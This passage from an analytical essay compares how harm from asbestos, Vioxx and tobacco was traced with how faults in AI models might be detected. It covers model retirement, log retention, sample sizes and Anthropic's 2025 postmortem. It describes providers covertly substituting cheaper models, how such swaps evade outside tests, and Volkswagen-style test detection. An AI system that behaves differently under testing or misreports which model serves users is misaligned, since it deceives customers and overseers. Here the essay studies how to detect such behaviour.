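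Researchers needed far fewer cases to link mesothelioma to asbestos. C. A. Sleggs, a physician in Kimberley, South Africa, noticed that some patients with fluid around their lungs did not respond to tuberculosis drugs, and that they had all come to the hospital from the same direction. He transferred them to Johannesburg, where biopsies identified 16 cases of mesothelioma. In 1960 researchers published a series of 33 cases, all but one linked to the asbestos mines of the north-west Cape. Several patients had never worked in a mine and had apparently only lived near one.

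Irving Selikoff, a doctor at the Mount Sinai School of Medicine in New York, and his colleagues began publishing studies of American insulation workers in 1964. The last column of the table gives the deaths that Lemen and Landrigan report in a group of 632 insulators. The delays come from Calhoun and Hiller.

| Disease | Usual delay | Other causes | Deaths among 632 insulators |
|---|---|---|---|
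| Asbestosis | 10 to 30 years | None, but doctors may mistake it for other lung diseases | 12 |
| Lung cancer | 20 to 30 years | Many, above all smoking | 45, when 6.6 were expected |
| Mesothelioma | 20 to 40 years | Very few | 4 |

Insulators breathed so much asbestos that their risk of lung cancer rose nearly sevenfold, and the excess deaths stood out. If the risk had risen by only a fifth, the study would have found about eight deaths where it expected 6.6, and the difference could have been chance. Four deaths from mesothelioma were hard to dismiss as chance because a group of that size would normally have none. Mesothelioma is a signature disease, one so rare without a particular cause that a few cases point to that cause. Asbestosis has only one cause by definition, but it is difficult to diagnose early and often kills through pneumonia or heart failure.

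Someone still had to count the cases, which is easier in a union because its members do similar work and researchers can follow them for years. *Mesothelioma mortality in asbestos workers* draws on 17,800 members of the insulators' union, whose deaths researchers monitored from 1967 to 1979. The researchers found 236 mesotheliomas in members up to the age of 80.

A signature disease shows which material caused the harm, but not which company sold it. Borel had worked for 33 years with insulation from several manufacturers, and the medical evidence at his trial indicated that nobody could tell which exposure had made him ill. A customer who wanted to punish the company responsible would have had the same difficulty.

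### What made sales fall

American asbestos consumption kept rising after Selikoff's first results and peaked at 803,000 tonnes in 1973. By 2000 it had fallen by 98%, to 14,600 tonnes. The table lists the main events in order.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1964 | Selikoff publishes his first results, and Johns-Manville begins putting health warnings on asbestos products |
| 1971–72 | The new federal workplace safety agency sets limits on asbestos dust |
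| 1973 | Consumption peaks, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) bans most spraying of asbestos insulation, and Borel's family wins on appeal |
| 1976 | Johns-Manville faces 159 new lawsuits, and its insurers refuse to renew its policies |
| 1977 | A lawyer for asbestos victims discovers the letters of the 1930s |
| 1978 | Johns-Manville faces 792 new lawsuits, and the government sends a warning to 400,000 doctors |
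| 1982 | Johns-Manville files for bankruptcy |
| 1989 | The EPA bans most asbestos products |
| 1991 | A federal appeal court overturns most of the ban |

Publicity alone did not reduce total sales in the nine years after 1964. Some buyers may have begun to hesitate during that time, but if so, new demand more than replaced them. Many buyers also faced little risk themselves. When a city laid asbestos-cement pipe or a developer had asbestos insulation installed, the workers they hired breathed the dust.

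Regulators and courts both acted shortly before or during the year of the peak, so the dates don't show how much each contributed to the fall. The bans of the 1970s can explain only a small part of it, because they covered sprayed asbestos, pipe and boiler insulation, patching compounds and artificial fireplace embers. Flanagan's breakdown for 1972 shows that flooring, cement pipe, roofing, gaskets and brakes made up about 85% of the market, and those uses remained legal throughout the decade. The limits on workplace dust affected more of the market, because they made asbestos more expensive to handle in any product.

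The courts also made selling asbestos more expensive. According to a summary of *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Prods. Corp* (1973) in the law reporter ELR, the manufacturers had neither tested their products nor used scientific knowledge that had been public for over 30 years. The decision exposed them to claims from workers they had never employed. Plaintiffs named Johns-Manville in perhaps 13,000 of the 20,000 suits they filed against the industry between 1968 and 1982. The old letters then undermined its defence that the medical evidence before 1964 had been too weak to require a warning.

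Lemen and Landrigan credit both regulation and lawsuits for the decline in asbestos use, and Flanagan attributes the shrinking market to bans and to "health and liability issues". Some manufacturers probably switched to substitutes because their customers asked them to. But a builder who avoids asbestos for fear of being sued is responding to the courts, even though sales fall just as they would if he had lost trust in the product.

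Johns-Manville's accounts are also evidence against a simple story of reputational punishment. Its total sales peaked in 1979, at $2.2 billion, six years after Borel and two years after the discovery of the letters. High inflation raised that figure, and the company also sold products other than asbestos, but its customers had plainly not deserted it. It was still solvent when it filed for bankruptcy in August 1982, and it filed because of the claims. Its assets at the end of the previous year were $2.3 billion. The average award was $16,000, and the company was spending another $23,400 per claim on its defence.

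The eventual penalty was large. Under the plan the court accepted in 1986, a trust for victims was to pay out $2.5 billion to $3 billion and receive between 50% and 80% of the company's common stock. Existing shareholders lost 94% of their claim on the company. But this cost fell on those who held shares in the 1980s, about fifty years after Brown wrote his letter. Many of them were pension funds and other institutions. A penalty that late could deter Brown only if he cared about the company's future shareholders.

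### The deaths that continued after sales fell

Calhoun and Hiller point out that no change in the company's operations after the mid-1960s could have undone most of the damage it later had to pay for. The fibres were already in people's lungs. If a product harms 10,000 people a year and each takes 30 years to fall ill, then when the first cases appear, 300,000 people are already on the way to illness and do not yet know it. In the United States, annual deaths from mesothelioma were still rising slowly in 2015, 42 years after asbestos consumption peaked.

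Lemen and Landrigan estimate that asbestos causes 12,000 to 15,000 American deaths a year, including 2,597 from mesothelioma in 2015. The EPA's estimate, quoted in the Star Tribune's *Trump administration pulls back on plans to rewrite Biden-era asbestos ban* (2025), is more than 40,000. Most of the difference probably comes from lung cancer, since researchers can count mesotheliomas but have to estimate how many lung cancers asbestos caused. Lemen and Landrigan also cite an estimate of 194,000 deaths worldwide from asbestos-related cancers in 2013.

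The United States still has no complete ban on asbestos. In 2024 the EPA prohibited most remaining uses of chrysotile, the only kind still in commercial use there. Some companies have up to 12 years to comply, according to *Advocates Hail Industry's Drop of Key Asbestos Ban Challenge* (Rodgers, 2026). In 2025 the agency announced that it would reconsider the rule, then changed its mind within weeks. Industry groups, unions and health campaigners all challenged the rule in court, from opposite sides. In November 2026 the Fifth Circuit ruled that none of them had shown a right to sue, according to the National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA's Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing*. The rule stands, but the court did not decide whether the EPA had the authority to make it.

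The United States now uses little new asbestos, with recent consumption at 500 tonnes or less a year (U.S. Geological Survey, 2025). The larger problem is the asbestos already in buildings, which the EPA found in 2024 to pose an unreasonable risk when disturbed. *EPA Delays Legacy Asbestos Rule Again, Seeks Industry Data* (Rodgers, 2026) reports that the agency missed its December 2025 deadline for proposing a rule and now plans to propose one by June 2027. That will be about 120 years after the first reported case of asbestosis.

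### Moving the hazard into a company that cannot pay

A long delay also gives a firm time to arrange its business so that victims can collect little or nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that making a component involves a hazardous process that will lead to $50 million of claims in 25 years. A large manufacturer that makes the component itself will have to pay them. If it instead buys the component from a small company with $2 million of assets, the victims can recover at most $2 million, and perhaps nothing if the small company has closed by then. The small company can therefore charge less for the component, and the manufacturer gets the lower price without the liability.

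Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, tested whether American firms were moving dangerous work into small companies to avoid liability. If they were, the number of small companies should have increased most in industries with serious occupational hazards. They ran regressions on the entry of small firms between 1967 and 1980, when courts were making it easier for injured workers to sue. They linked the change in liability rules to substantial changes in the entry of small corporations in risky sectors, and concluded that this kind of divestiture may be a significant problem. The evidence is indirect, since the regressions do not show why founders set up the new firms.

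*Accidents Waiting to Happen* casts some doubt on the finding. It compares American states that imposed strict liability for hazardous waste at different times, and finds that liability reduced the frequency and severity of accidental releases. Small firms may have specialised in the riskier processes because they were partly protected from claims, but their number did not necessarily grow because of the laws. The paper studies pollution, and a leak may be discovered sooner than a cancer, so it does not refute Ringleb and Wiggins on diseases that develop slowly.

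In *Growing Out of Trouble?*, Gormley and Matsa (2011) followed 2,209 large firms whose workers were already handling one of 121 chemicals when scientists identified it as a carcinogen. Within a few years, these firms were about 10% larger on average than similar unexposed firms, often because they had bought unrelated businesses that generated a lot of cash. The growth was concentrated in financially weak firms, which suggests that managers were trying to protect the firm and their own jobs from future claims.

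The two results are compatible. A firm cannot transfer its liability for workers who have already breathed the chemical, but it can choose who will do the dangerous work from now on. Using an independent supplier protects the firm better than using a subsidiary. Gormley and Matsa doubt that a subsidiary would protect its parent, because courts can hold a parent company responsible for its subsidiary's debts.

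An AI developer could use a similar arrangement. Many small companies build products on a large developer's model, and the user of a tutoring or companionship app may have a contract only with the small company. If the harm takes five years to appear, that company may no longer exist. The victim might be able to sue the developer, depending on the law and on who caused the fault. The developer would be easier to find than most asbestos suppliers, because few companies train the largest models.

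### When the model disappears before the harm appears

When a chatbot's harmful reply does damage, it usually does so quickly. Slow harms are most likely to build up through use, as when a worker loses a skill because AI now does the task for her. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one growth 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study was observational, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients may explain part of the drop.

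If the doctors did lose skill, they lost it within months. Researchers noticed because hospitals already recorded how often doctors found growths. Nobody keeps a comparable record of how well office workers write or reason without help, so a similar loss in other jobs could go unmeasured for years.

Developers commonly replace their models within months. Suppose that dependence on a chatbot becomes harmful after three years of daily use, and that the developer releases a new model every six months. By the time the harm appears, the user has used six models. Like Borel, she cannot tell which exposure caused the harm, and if she has also changed providers, she cannot tell which company was responsible. Tests before release have the same problem as the 1945 shipyard survey, because a test that lasts a few weeks cannot rule out an effect that takes three years to appear.

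Replacing a model sometimes removes a flaw by accident, but a successor trained in the same way, or on the old model's replies, may inherit it. The detection lag should therefore be measured across all versions, from the first model with the flaw to the flaw's public discovery. A developer that keeps its name can still lose customers over a retired model. But it can tell them, perhaps truthfully, that the faulty version is no longer on sale, and customers who believe this have less reason to leave. The managers who approved the old model may also have left the company.

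According to Calhoun and Hiller, about eleven million Americans were exposed to asbestos dust at work over several decades. A popular chatbot can gain more users than that in a few months, so a flaw in it could affect a very large number of people even if it stayed hidden for only two years.

Retired AI models can be easier to investigate than old asbestos products. Nobody could repeat Borel's 33 years of work to see what each manufacturer's insulation had done to him, but a developer can rerun a retired model if it has kept the weights, the numbers set by training that largely determine how the model behaves. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, Anthropic, which makes Claude, promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone who downloaded them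 can retest the model, whatever the developer does later.

A model's weights alone may not be enough to reconstruct what users experienced. The developer also has to keep the hidden instructions, filters and search tools used with the model at the time, and outsiders need permission to run the tests. To study a harm like dependence, researchers would also need a record of who used which model and for how long, similar to the insulators' membership list. Developers have much of this information in their logs, but they also have good privacy reasons to delete those logs.

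Fear of lawsuits also gives companies a reason to delete records. Calhoun and Hiller warn that the threat of lawsuits can lead managers to withhold information from victims when releasing it early would do the most to prevent further injuries. The letters of the 1930s damaged Johns-Manville only because somebody had kept them for four decades. A developer's lawyers could conclude that the company should destroy old models and logs unless the law requires it to keep them.

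Even if investigators had the old model and complete logs, they would probably have no equivalent of mesothelioma to start from. People lost skills, grew dependent on things and took bad advice long before chatbots existed, so a handful of such cases would not point to AI the way a few rare tumours pointed to asbestos.

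## Tracing harm to its cause: Vioxx and the common heart attack

The painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) caused heart attacks, which are also common among people who never took it, so there was no signature disease like mesothelioma to identify the drug as the cause. Kravitz (2006), in *Author's Reply*, notes that doctors prescribed it to more than 80 million patients between its approval on 21 May 1999 and its withdrawal on 30 September 2004.

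In the trial that ended the sale of Vioxx, patients taking the drug had 1.50 serious clotting events, mainly heart attacks and strokes, per 100 patient-years (100 patients followed for one year), compared with 0.78 for patients on a placebo. About half of the events in the Vioxx group would therefore have happened anyway, and nothing about an individual patient showed whether Vioxx had caused their event.

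Doctors were hardly better able to trace the harm to Vioxx. A doctor with 50 such patients on the drug would expect 0.75 events a year instead of 0.39. She would see none in nearly half of all years, and one heart attack in a patient of about 60 would not make her suspect the painkiller.

### VIGOR and the naproxen explanation

Older painkillers such as naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. COX-1 helps protect the stomach lining, so blocking it can cause ulcers and bleeding. Vioxx blocks only COX-2, so Merck hoped it would relieve pain with less damage to the stomach.

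The VIGOR trial tested this in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, November 2000) reported the results. Half the patients took a standard dose of naproxen, and half took Vioxx at twice the highest dose approved for long-term use. Over a median of nine months, patients on Vioxx had 2.1 cases of ulcers, bleeding and similar problems per 100 patient-years, compared with 4.5 for those on naproxen.

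But 0.4% of the Vioxx group had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of the naproxen group. The paper presented this as a lower risk with naproxen. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them.

Both explanations were biologically plausible. Naproxen makes blood platelets less likely to clump together, as aspirin does. Vioxx reduces the body's production of prostacyclin, a substance that also stops platelets from clumping. According to *Eicosanoids, prostacyclin and cyclooxygenase in the cardiovascular system*, this effect had raised concerns about the heart before any clinical data were available.

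The size of the difference was harder to explain. The full count was 20 heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx and 4 among those taking naproxen, in groups of almost equal size. If Vioxx was harmless, naproxen must have prevented four out of every five heart attacks.

### When the risk became visible

In *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004) asked when someone tracking the combined trial results would have noticed the danger. They used cumulative meta-analysis, which pools all the results available at one date and repeats the calculation whenever results from a new trial appear. They found 18 trials in patients with arthritis or back pain, all sponsored by Merck.

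Before Jüni and colleagues added VIGOR, their pooled trials of Vioxx contained 16 heart attacks among 5,193 patients, and there was no sign of a difference in risk between patients on Vioxx and the others. VIGOR added 24 more heart attacks. By the end of 2000 there were 52 among 20,742 patients, and patients on Vioxx had 2.30 times the risk of the others, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.22 to 4.33. Jüni and colleagues concluded that Vioxx should have left the market several years earlier.

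They also pooled 11 observational studies of naproxen, which together suggested that the drug lowers heart attack risk by about 14%. Merck-funded studies tended to find a larger benefit. If 14% is right, the fivefold difference in VIGOR means that Vioxx still carried about 4.3 times the heart attack risk of taking nothing.

The weak point in their case is that nearly half of the heart attacks occurred in VIGOR. In the trials that compared Vioxx with a placebo, the risk ratio was only 1.04. But its confidence interval ran from 0.34 to 3.12, so those trials could not rule out a tripling of the risk.

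Ross and colleagues later pooled 30 placebo-controlled trials, some of them unpublished, and counted deaths as well as clotting events. HealthDay's *Rofecoxib Cardiovascular Risk Apparent in Late 2000* reports that by December 2000 the rate was 2.18 times as high on Vioxx. Data to June 2001 lowered that figure to 1.35, and by September 2004 it was 1.43. An analyst in late 2000 would have been right about the direction and far off about the size. The evidence at that point justified a prominent warning and a placebo-controlled trial designed to measure the risk to the heart. It is less clear that it justified a withdrawal. Vioxx's label carried a warning about heart attacks and strokes from April 2002, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*

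Most of the trials also enrolled few people with heart disease, which made the drug look safer than it was in ordinary use. Jüni and colleagues calculated that Vioxx would cause one extra heart attack a year for every 556 patients like those in the trials. Among Vioxx users in Tennessee's Medicaid programme, more than 40% of whom had a history of cardiovascular disease, the figure was one for every 70.

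### APPROVe and the withdrawal

The decisive evidence came from APPROVe, a trial Merck was running to find a new use for the drug. It tested whether three years of Vioxx would stop precancerous growths from returning in the bowel. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports on 1,287 patients who took 25 mg of Vioxx a day and 1,299 who took an identical-looking placebo. A committee that did not know which patients had taken Vioxx confirmed clotting events in 46 patients on the drug and 26 on placebo. The risk ratio was 1.92, with a confidence interval of 1.19 to 3.11.

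The trial ended about two months early, on the recommendation of its safety board and steering committee, and Merck withdrew Vioxx the same day. Because the trial compared Vioxx with a placebo, nobody could attribute the difference to naproxen. If Merck had not been looking for a new use for the drug, such a long comparison with placebo might have come much later.

The two groups in APPROVe had similar rates for the first 18 months, and Merck's announcement described the risk as applying to patients who took the drug for longer. Jüni and colleagues disagreed because they found a similar ratio in trials shorter than six months, though those trials had few heart attacks.

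In 2005, David Graham of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and his colleagues estimated the total harm from Vioxx. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* gives their estimate as up to 120,000 cardiovascular events in the United States, 40,000 to 60,000 of them fatal. The number of deaths is especially uncertain because ten patients died in each group of the APPROVe trial.

Even the highest figure, 120,000 events, would have been hard to spot in national statistics. Over the drug's time on the market, it comes to about 22,000 a year. Americans were having very roughly a million heart attacks a year, so the drug would have raised the total by about 2%.

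### The dispute over what Merck knew

In December 2005 the editors of the journal that had published VIGOR publicly criticised the paper. *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) reported that the VIGOR paper had left out three heart attacks, all in the Vioxx group, so its results were based on 17 instead of 20. A memo dated 5 July 2000 showed that at least two of the authors knew about these three more than four months before publication. The editors also found that someone had deleted other cardiovascular data from the manuscript two days before submitting it.

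According to CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal, Merck replied that the three heart attacks had happened after a cut-off date set in advance. A response to *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* defending Merck adds that the company presented the later data publicly at an FDA hearing in February 2001. *Thought Leader* (2006), a Pharmaceutical Executive piece about Thomas Schnitzer, one of the trial's investigators, includes the claim that investigators outside Merck did not know about the additional events until six months after publication. Heinley (2006), writing for Merck in *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, called any suggestion that the company had acted improperly "simply false".

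The main result was clear even without the three missing cases. Including them raised the risk ratio from 4.25 to 5.00, and chance is a poor explanation for either figure. But leaving them out strengthened the paper's reassuring claim that the excess lay mainly in the 4% of patients who should have been taking aspirin for existing heart trouble. Among the other 96%, the published data implied 9 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen, a difference that was not statistically significant. The full count was 12 and 4, which is still not quite significant but is harder to dismiss.

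Internal e-mails that emerged after the withdrawal are more damaging. In one, a senior Merck researcher said the risk was "clearly there". So at least some people at Merck took the danger seriously in 2000, though executives may still have believed the naproxen explanation, which no trial had yet ruled out.

The full VIGOR count was public from February 2001, yet Vioxx still brought in $2.5 billion in 2003. Few patients read FDA hearing papers, and a patient who did would have found experts disagreeing about what the count meant.

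### What the withdrawal cost Merck

Merck's shares lost about 27% of their value, or roughly $27 billion, on the day of the withdrawal. Investors were pricing in the end of Vioxx sales and a wave of lawsuits, so the fall does not measure how much trust Merck lost among patients.

Merck at first fought the lawsuits one at a time and won most of those that reached a verdict. Its lawyers could point to each plaintiff's other risk factors, such as age or smoking. In November 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of about 27,000 lawsuits, without admitting fault. Under the settlement, claimants did not have to prove what had caused their heart attack or stroke, only that it had happened, that they had received at least 30 pills, and that they had probably been taking them in the two weeks before.

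The payment was less than two years of Vioxx sales at the 2003 rate. By the time of the settlement, Merck's shares were trading above their price just before the withdrawal. Merck bought a large rival, Schering-Plough, in 2009. In 2011 it agreed to pay another $950 million and to plead guilty to a misdemeanour for promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use.

### How many cases it takes

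A short calculation gives the number of patients needed to detect a harm like this. If the ordinary rate of events is *a*, the raised rate is *b*, and each group contributes *n* patient-years, the groups should differ by about (*b* − *a*)*n* events. Chance alone makes that difference vary by about √((*a* + *b*)*n*).

Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real increase, with a test that gives a false alarm only 5% of the time when there is none. The expected difference then has to be about 2.8 times the chance variation, which gives

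*n* = 7.84 × (*a* + *b*) / (*b* − *a*)²

The same formula works for a rare fault in an AI system, with conversations in place of patient-years. The AI rates in the table are invented.

| What researchers compare | Rates | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Vioxx and placebo, as in APPROVe | 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years | 3,450 patient-years |
| Two versions of a chatbot, one with twice the fault rate | 2 and 1 per 10,000 conversations | 235,000 conversations |
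| The same, while checking for 1,000 kinds of fault | 2 and 1 per 10,000 | 720,000 conversations |
| The same single fault, found by a filter that also flags 1 harmless conversation in 1,000 | About 12 and 11 flagged per 10,000 | 1.8 million conversations |

APPROVe had 3,059 patient-years on Vioxx and 3,327 on placebo, slightly fewer than the 3,450 per group that the formula requires, so its chance of detecting the increase was a little under 80%. A doctor with 50 patients on the drug and 50 similar patients off it would have needed 69 years to reach 3,450 patient-years in each group.

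A person who has ten chatbot conversations a day would need 64 years to fill one of the two groups in the second row. A provider that handles a million a day could fill both in about half a day. It can also choose at random which users get the new version, so it can run the equivalent of APPROVe without waiting three years for results.

The third row is larger because a provider rarely knows in advance which fault to look for. Checking for 1,000 kinds of fault at the 5% level would produce about 50 false alarms even if nothing had changed, so each check has to be stricter.

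The fourth row allows for errors in recognising the fault. Doctors can usually confirm a heart attack, but a program that searches conversations for bad advice will also flag some good advice. When the fault is rare, these false alarms outnumber the real cases. If nobody can tell a slanted recommendation from an honest one by reading it, collecting more conversations will not help.

### Three faults in Claude's answers

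In August 2025, users of Claude began to complain that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models:

- From 5 August, some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs, which gave worse answers. This affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change on 29 August.
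- From 25 August, some answers to English questions contained stray Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.
- From late August, a bug in the software that prepares the model for Google's chips sometimes made it discard the most probable next word.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the first fault had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. But the company found the early complaints hard to distinguish from the usual ones and did not open an investigation until late August. Its own tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately connect them with the change made that day.

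Stray Thai characters in English answers are the closest example here to a signature disease, and Anthropic reversed the change that caused them after eight days. Anthropic took 30 days to deploy a fix for the first fault, which only made poor answers more frequent. The comparison is rough because the stray characters appeared at about the time the investigation began.

The first fault also affected users unevenly. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the same exchange tended to go there too. Some people had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing, so their reports contradicted one another. Because of this clustering, a provider needs more conversations than the formula gives, since the formula treats each one as independent.

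Anthropic traced all three faults within about six weeks, whereas Vioxx stayed on sale for more than five years. Users' complaints started the investigation, so reputation helped get the faults fixed. Willison, in *Anthropic*, thought the company's reputation for running its models reliably had taken "a notable hit". But these faults made the product worse at tasks people were checking, such as writing code, and the company had strong reason to fix them. A fault that a provider found and kept quiet about would not appear in any public record.

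### Paying for one model and getting another

In its account, Anthropic denies ever lowering quality because of demand or server load. Its customers had no direct way to check this. A provider could save money by answering some requests with a smaller model or a compressed copy of the advertised one, and many of the answers would look the same.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) tried to detect such substitutions from the outside. They collected answers from a service and from a trusted copy of the same model, then tested whether both sets could have come from one source. With about ten answers per question, the test had a median detection rate of 77% across the alterations they tried. Of 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published. Compression or different settings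 can also cause such differences, so they do not prove deceit, but a customer would probably not have noticed them.

A provider that wants to avoid detection can make the test much harder. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that methods that rely only on the text of the answers are weak against subtle changes and against providers that randomly swap models for some requests.

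The sample-size calculation, with a small adjustment for common events, shows why randomly swapping in a cheaper model is hard to detect. Suppose the advertised model fails 10% of a customer's test questions and the cheap one fails 20%. If the provider always uses the cheap model, the customer needs about 200 questions per group to detect it. If the provider uses it for one request in ten, it saves only a tenth as much, but the overall failure rate is 11% and the customer needs about 14,700 questions per group.

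Cai and colleagues got better results from the probabilities that a model assigns to each word, but many services do not reveal them. Gao and colleagues' method also needs a trusted copy of the model, which customers can obtain only if the developer has published the weights. Customers of a closed model can save old answers and compare them with new ones. This may show that something changed, but not whether the provider switched models or edited the hidden instructions.

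### Who holds the data

Tracing a harm requires records of who was exposed and what happened to them. For Vioxx, these were prescriptions and medical files, and some American health insurers held both for the same patients.

Whether the link between Vioxx and heart attacks could be detected depended on the form of the records. *Annotation analysis for testing drug safety signals using unstructured clinical notes* examined doctors' notes from before 2005 on patients with rheumatoid arthritis. The odds of a heart attack appearing in the notes were about twice as high after a mention of Vioxx, a result very unlikely to be due to chance. The standard diagnosis codes for the same patients showed no significant link. The search was much easier than it would have been in 2000 because the researchers already knew what to look for.

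For AI systems, the two records are usually in different hands.

| Who | Which model gave the answer | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI provider | Known, for as long as it keeps the logs | Mostly unknown, unless the user complains or returns to the subject |
| Business that builds on the model | The model's name, but often not changes behind it | Often known, such as a crash or a refund |
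| Hospital, bank or court | Rarely recorded | Known |
| Individual user | The product's name, perhaps not the version | Known, for one person |

A provider can therefore trace faults that appear during a conversation much more easily than harms that come after it. Outside the provider, businesses that use AI for their own work may be best placed to trace those later harms. A software company, for example, can compare its crash rates before and after a change of model, though it sees only its own share of the traffic.

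Linking the provider's logs to medical or financial records would expose private conversations, and neither the provider nor the institutions that hold those records have much reason to propose it. Without such a link, a hospital that suspected that a chatbot was persuading people to delay treatment would have to ask its patients which chatbot they had used, and few would know which version.

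## Who controls the evidence: tobacco and products built to pass tests

Two studies published in 1950 linked smoking to lung cancer, yet cigarette sales per American adult rose by more than a fifth over the next 13 years, to a peak of about 4,300 cigarettes a year in 1963. Manufacturers could not keep the finding secret, so they paid for research and advertising that made it look unsettled. Later they sold "light" cigarettes, whose low tar readings came from an official test that did not reflect how people smoke. Volkswagen went further and programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them.

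### The studies of 1950

Wynder and Graham's *Tobacco Smoking as a Possible Etiologic Factor in Bronchiogenic Carcinoma* reported on 605 American men with lung cancer, 96.5% of whom had smoked at least moderately heavily for many years, compared with 73.7% of male hospital patients without cancer. A few months later, Doll and Hill published *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, which compared 649 men with lung cancer in London hospitals with 649 similar men with other diseases. Only 2 of the cancer patients had never smoked, compared with 27 of the others, so the odds of being a smoker were about 14 times as high among the cancer patients.

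Individual doctors could hardly have noticed the link between smoking and lung cancer. *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist* (Kinlen, 2005) reports that 80% of British men smoked in 1950, so a doctor learned very little from finding out that a lung cancer patient smoked. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* recounts that lung cancer had once been rare, but many experts attributed its rise to better diagnosis or car exhaust. Two German studies, from 1939 and 1943, had already linked the disease to cigarettes, but English-speaking scientists seldom cited them until much later. *Medicine and the Public* adds that an earlier British analysis carried little weight because it relied on statistical correlations, which many doctors did not yet accept as evidence of a cause.

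### The Frank Statement and the research it promised

In December 1953, after experiments in which cigarette tar gave mice tumours, the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton at the Plaza Hotel in New York. They agreed to set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, Hill & Knowlton ran the committee from one floor below its own offices.

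The committee announced itself on 4 January 1954 with "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement that ran in more than 400 newspapers and reached an estimated 43 million Americans, according to *Jan. 4, 1954*, a document in the industry's archives. In it, the companies questioned the evidence against smoking, said they believed their products were not harmful to health, and promised to pay for research into smoking's health effects.

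Tobacco companies paid for research, but much of it was basic work on cancer and heart disease that could continue for decades without testing whether cigarettes caused either. In 1969 an executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product". The companies only had to give smokers a reason to wait for more research, not prove that smoking was safe.

In 1964 a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General, the government's chief public health spokesman, concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. According to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, smokers in seven studies that followed people over time died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers. The committee set aside two American Tobacco Company studies that had found no extra deaths among the company's heavily smoking workforce. Those studies did not record which workers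 smoked, and they compared the workers with the general population, which includes people too ill to hold a job. Such a comparison can hide a real harm even if all its numbers are correct.

The research committee changed its name to the Council for Tobacco Research that year and operated until 1998, when the four largest manufacturers agreed in a settlement to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, close the council and make millions of internal documents public. The companies' papers had become the best evidence of what they had known, but the public could read most of them only after lawsuits forced their release.

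In 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had spent about fifty years deceiving the public about the dangers of smoking. She called the research committee "a sophisticated public relations vehicle". She also ordered the companies to publish corrections, but appeals delayed the first until November 2017.

### What lowered smoking

| Year | American adults who smoked | Changes since the previous date |
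|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 42% | Surgeon General's report |
| 1980 | 33% | Warning labels, then a ban on broadcast advertising |
| 1990 | 26% | Official reports on second-hand smoke and addiction |
| 2000 | 23% | The 1998 settlement and the price rise that followed |
| 2010 | 19% | State smoking bans and a higher federal tax |
| 2021 | 12% | A minimum age of 21, and competition from e-cigarettes |

Information about the harm had some effect on cigarette sales. Sales per adult dipped after the bad publicity of 1953 and again after the 1964 report, but recovered at least partly each time. From 1967 to 1970, American broadcasters had to carry free anti-smoking messages to balance cigarette advertisements, and sales per adult fell every year. When the advertisements ended in 1971, so did most of the free messages, and sales rose slightly. Repeated warnings on television seem to have reduced sales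 more than a single report did. *Tobacco smoking and the British doctors' cohort* credits Doll's early findings with a large influence on the decline in smoking, but does not measure the effect.

The effect of price is easier to measure. In rich countries, a 10% rise in the price of cigarettes typically reduces consumption by about 4%. Smoking bans also help. *Effect of smoke-free workplaces on smoking behaviour* (Fichtenberg and Glantz, 2002) pooled 26 studies and found that a workplace ban went with a fall of 3.8 percentage points in the share of employees who smoked. Those who kept smoking had about three fewer cigarettes a day.

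Smokers' own lawsuits achieved very little for four decades, because juries tended to blame the smoker and the companies appealed the few verdicts they lost. The states' lawsuits worked partly as a tax on the smokers who had been misled, because the companies passed much of the penalty on to them in higher prices. On the day of the 1998 settlement, the largest manufacturers raised the price of a pack by 45 cents, or roughly 20%. The usual estimate of how demand responds to price implies that sales would then fall by about 8%, and they fell by between 6% and 7% in 1999.

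No study can cleanly separate the effects of these causes on the decline, since governments raised taxes and banned smoking partly because the medical evidence had persuaded voters. But the largest effects came slowly, through the law. Buyers who distrusted one cigarette maker could only switch to another whose product had the same fault.

### Addiction

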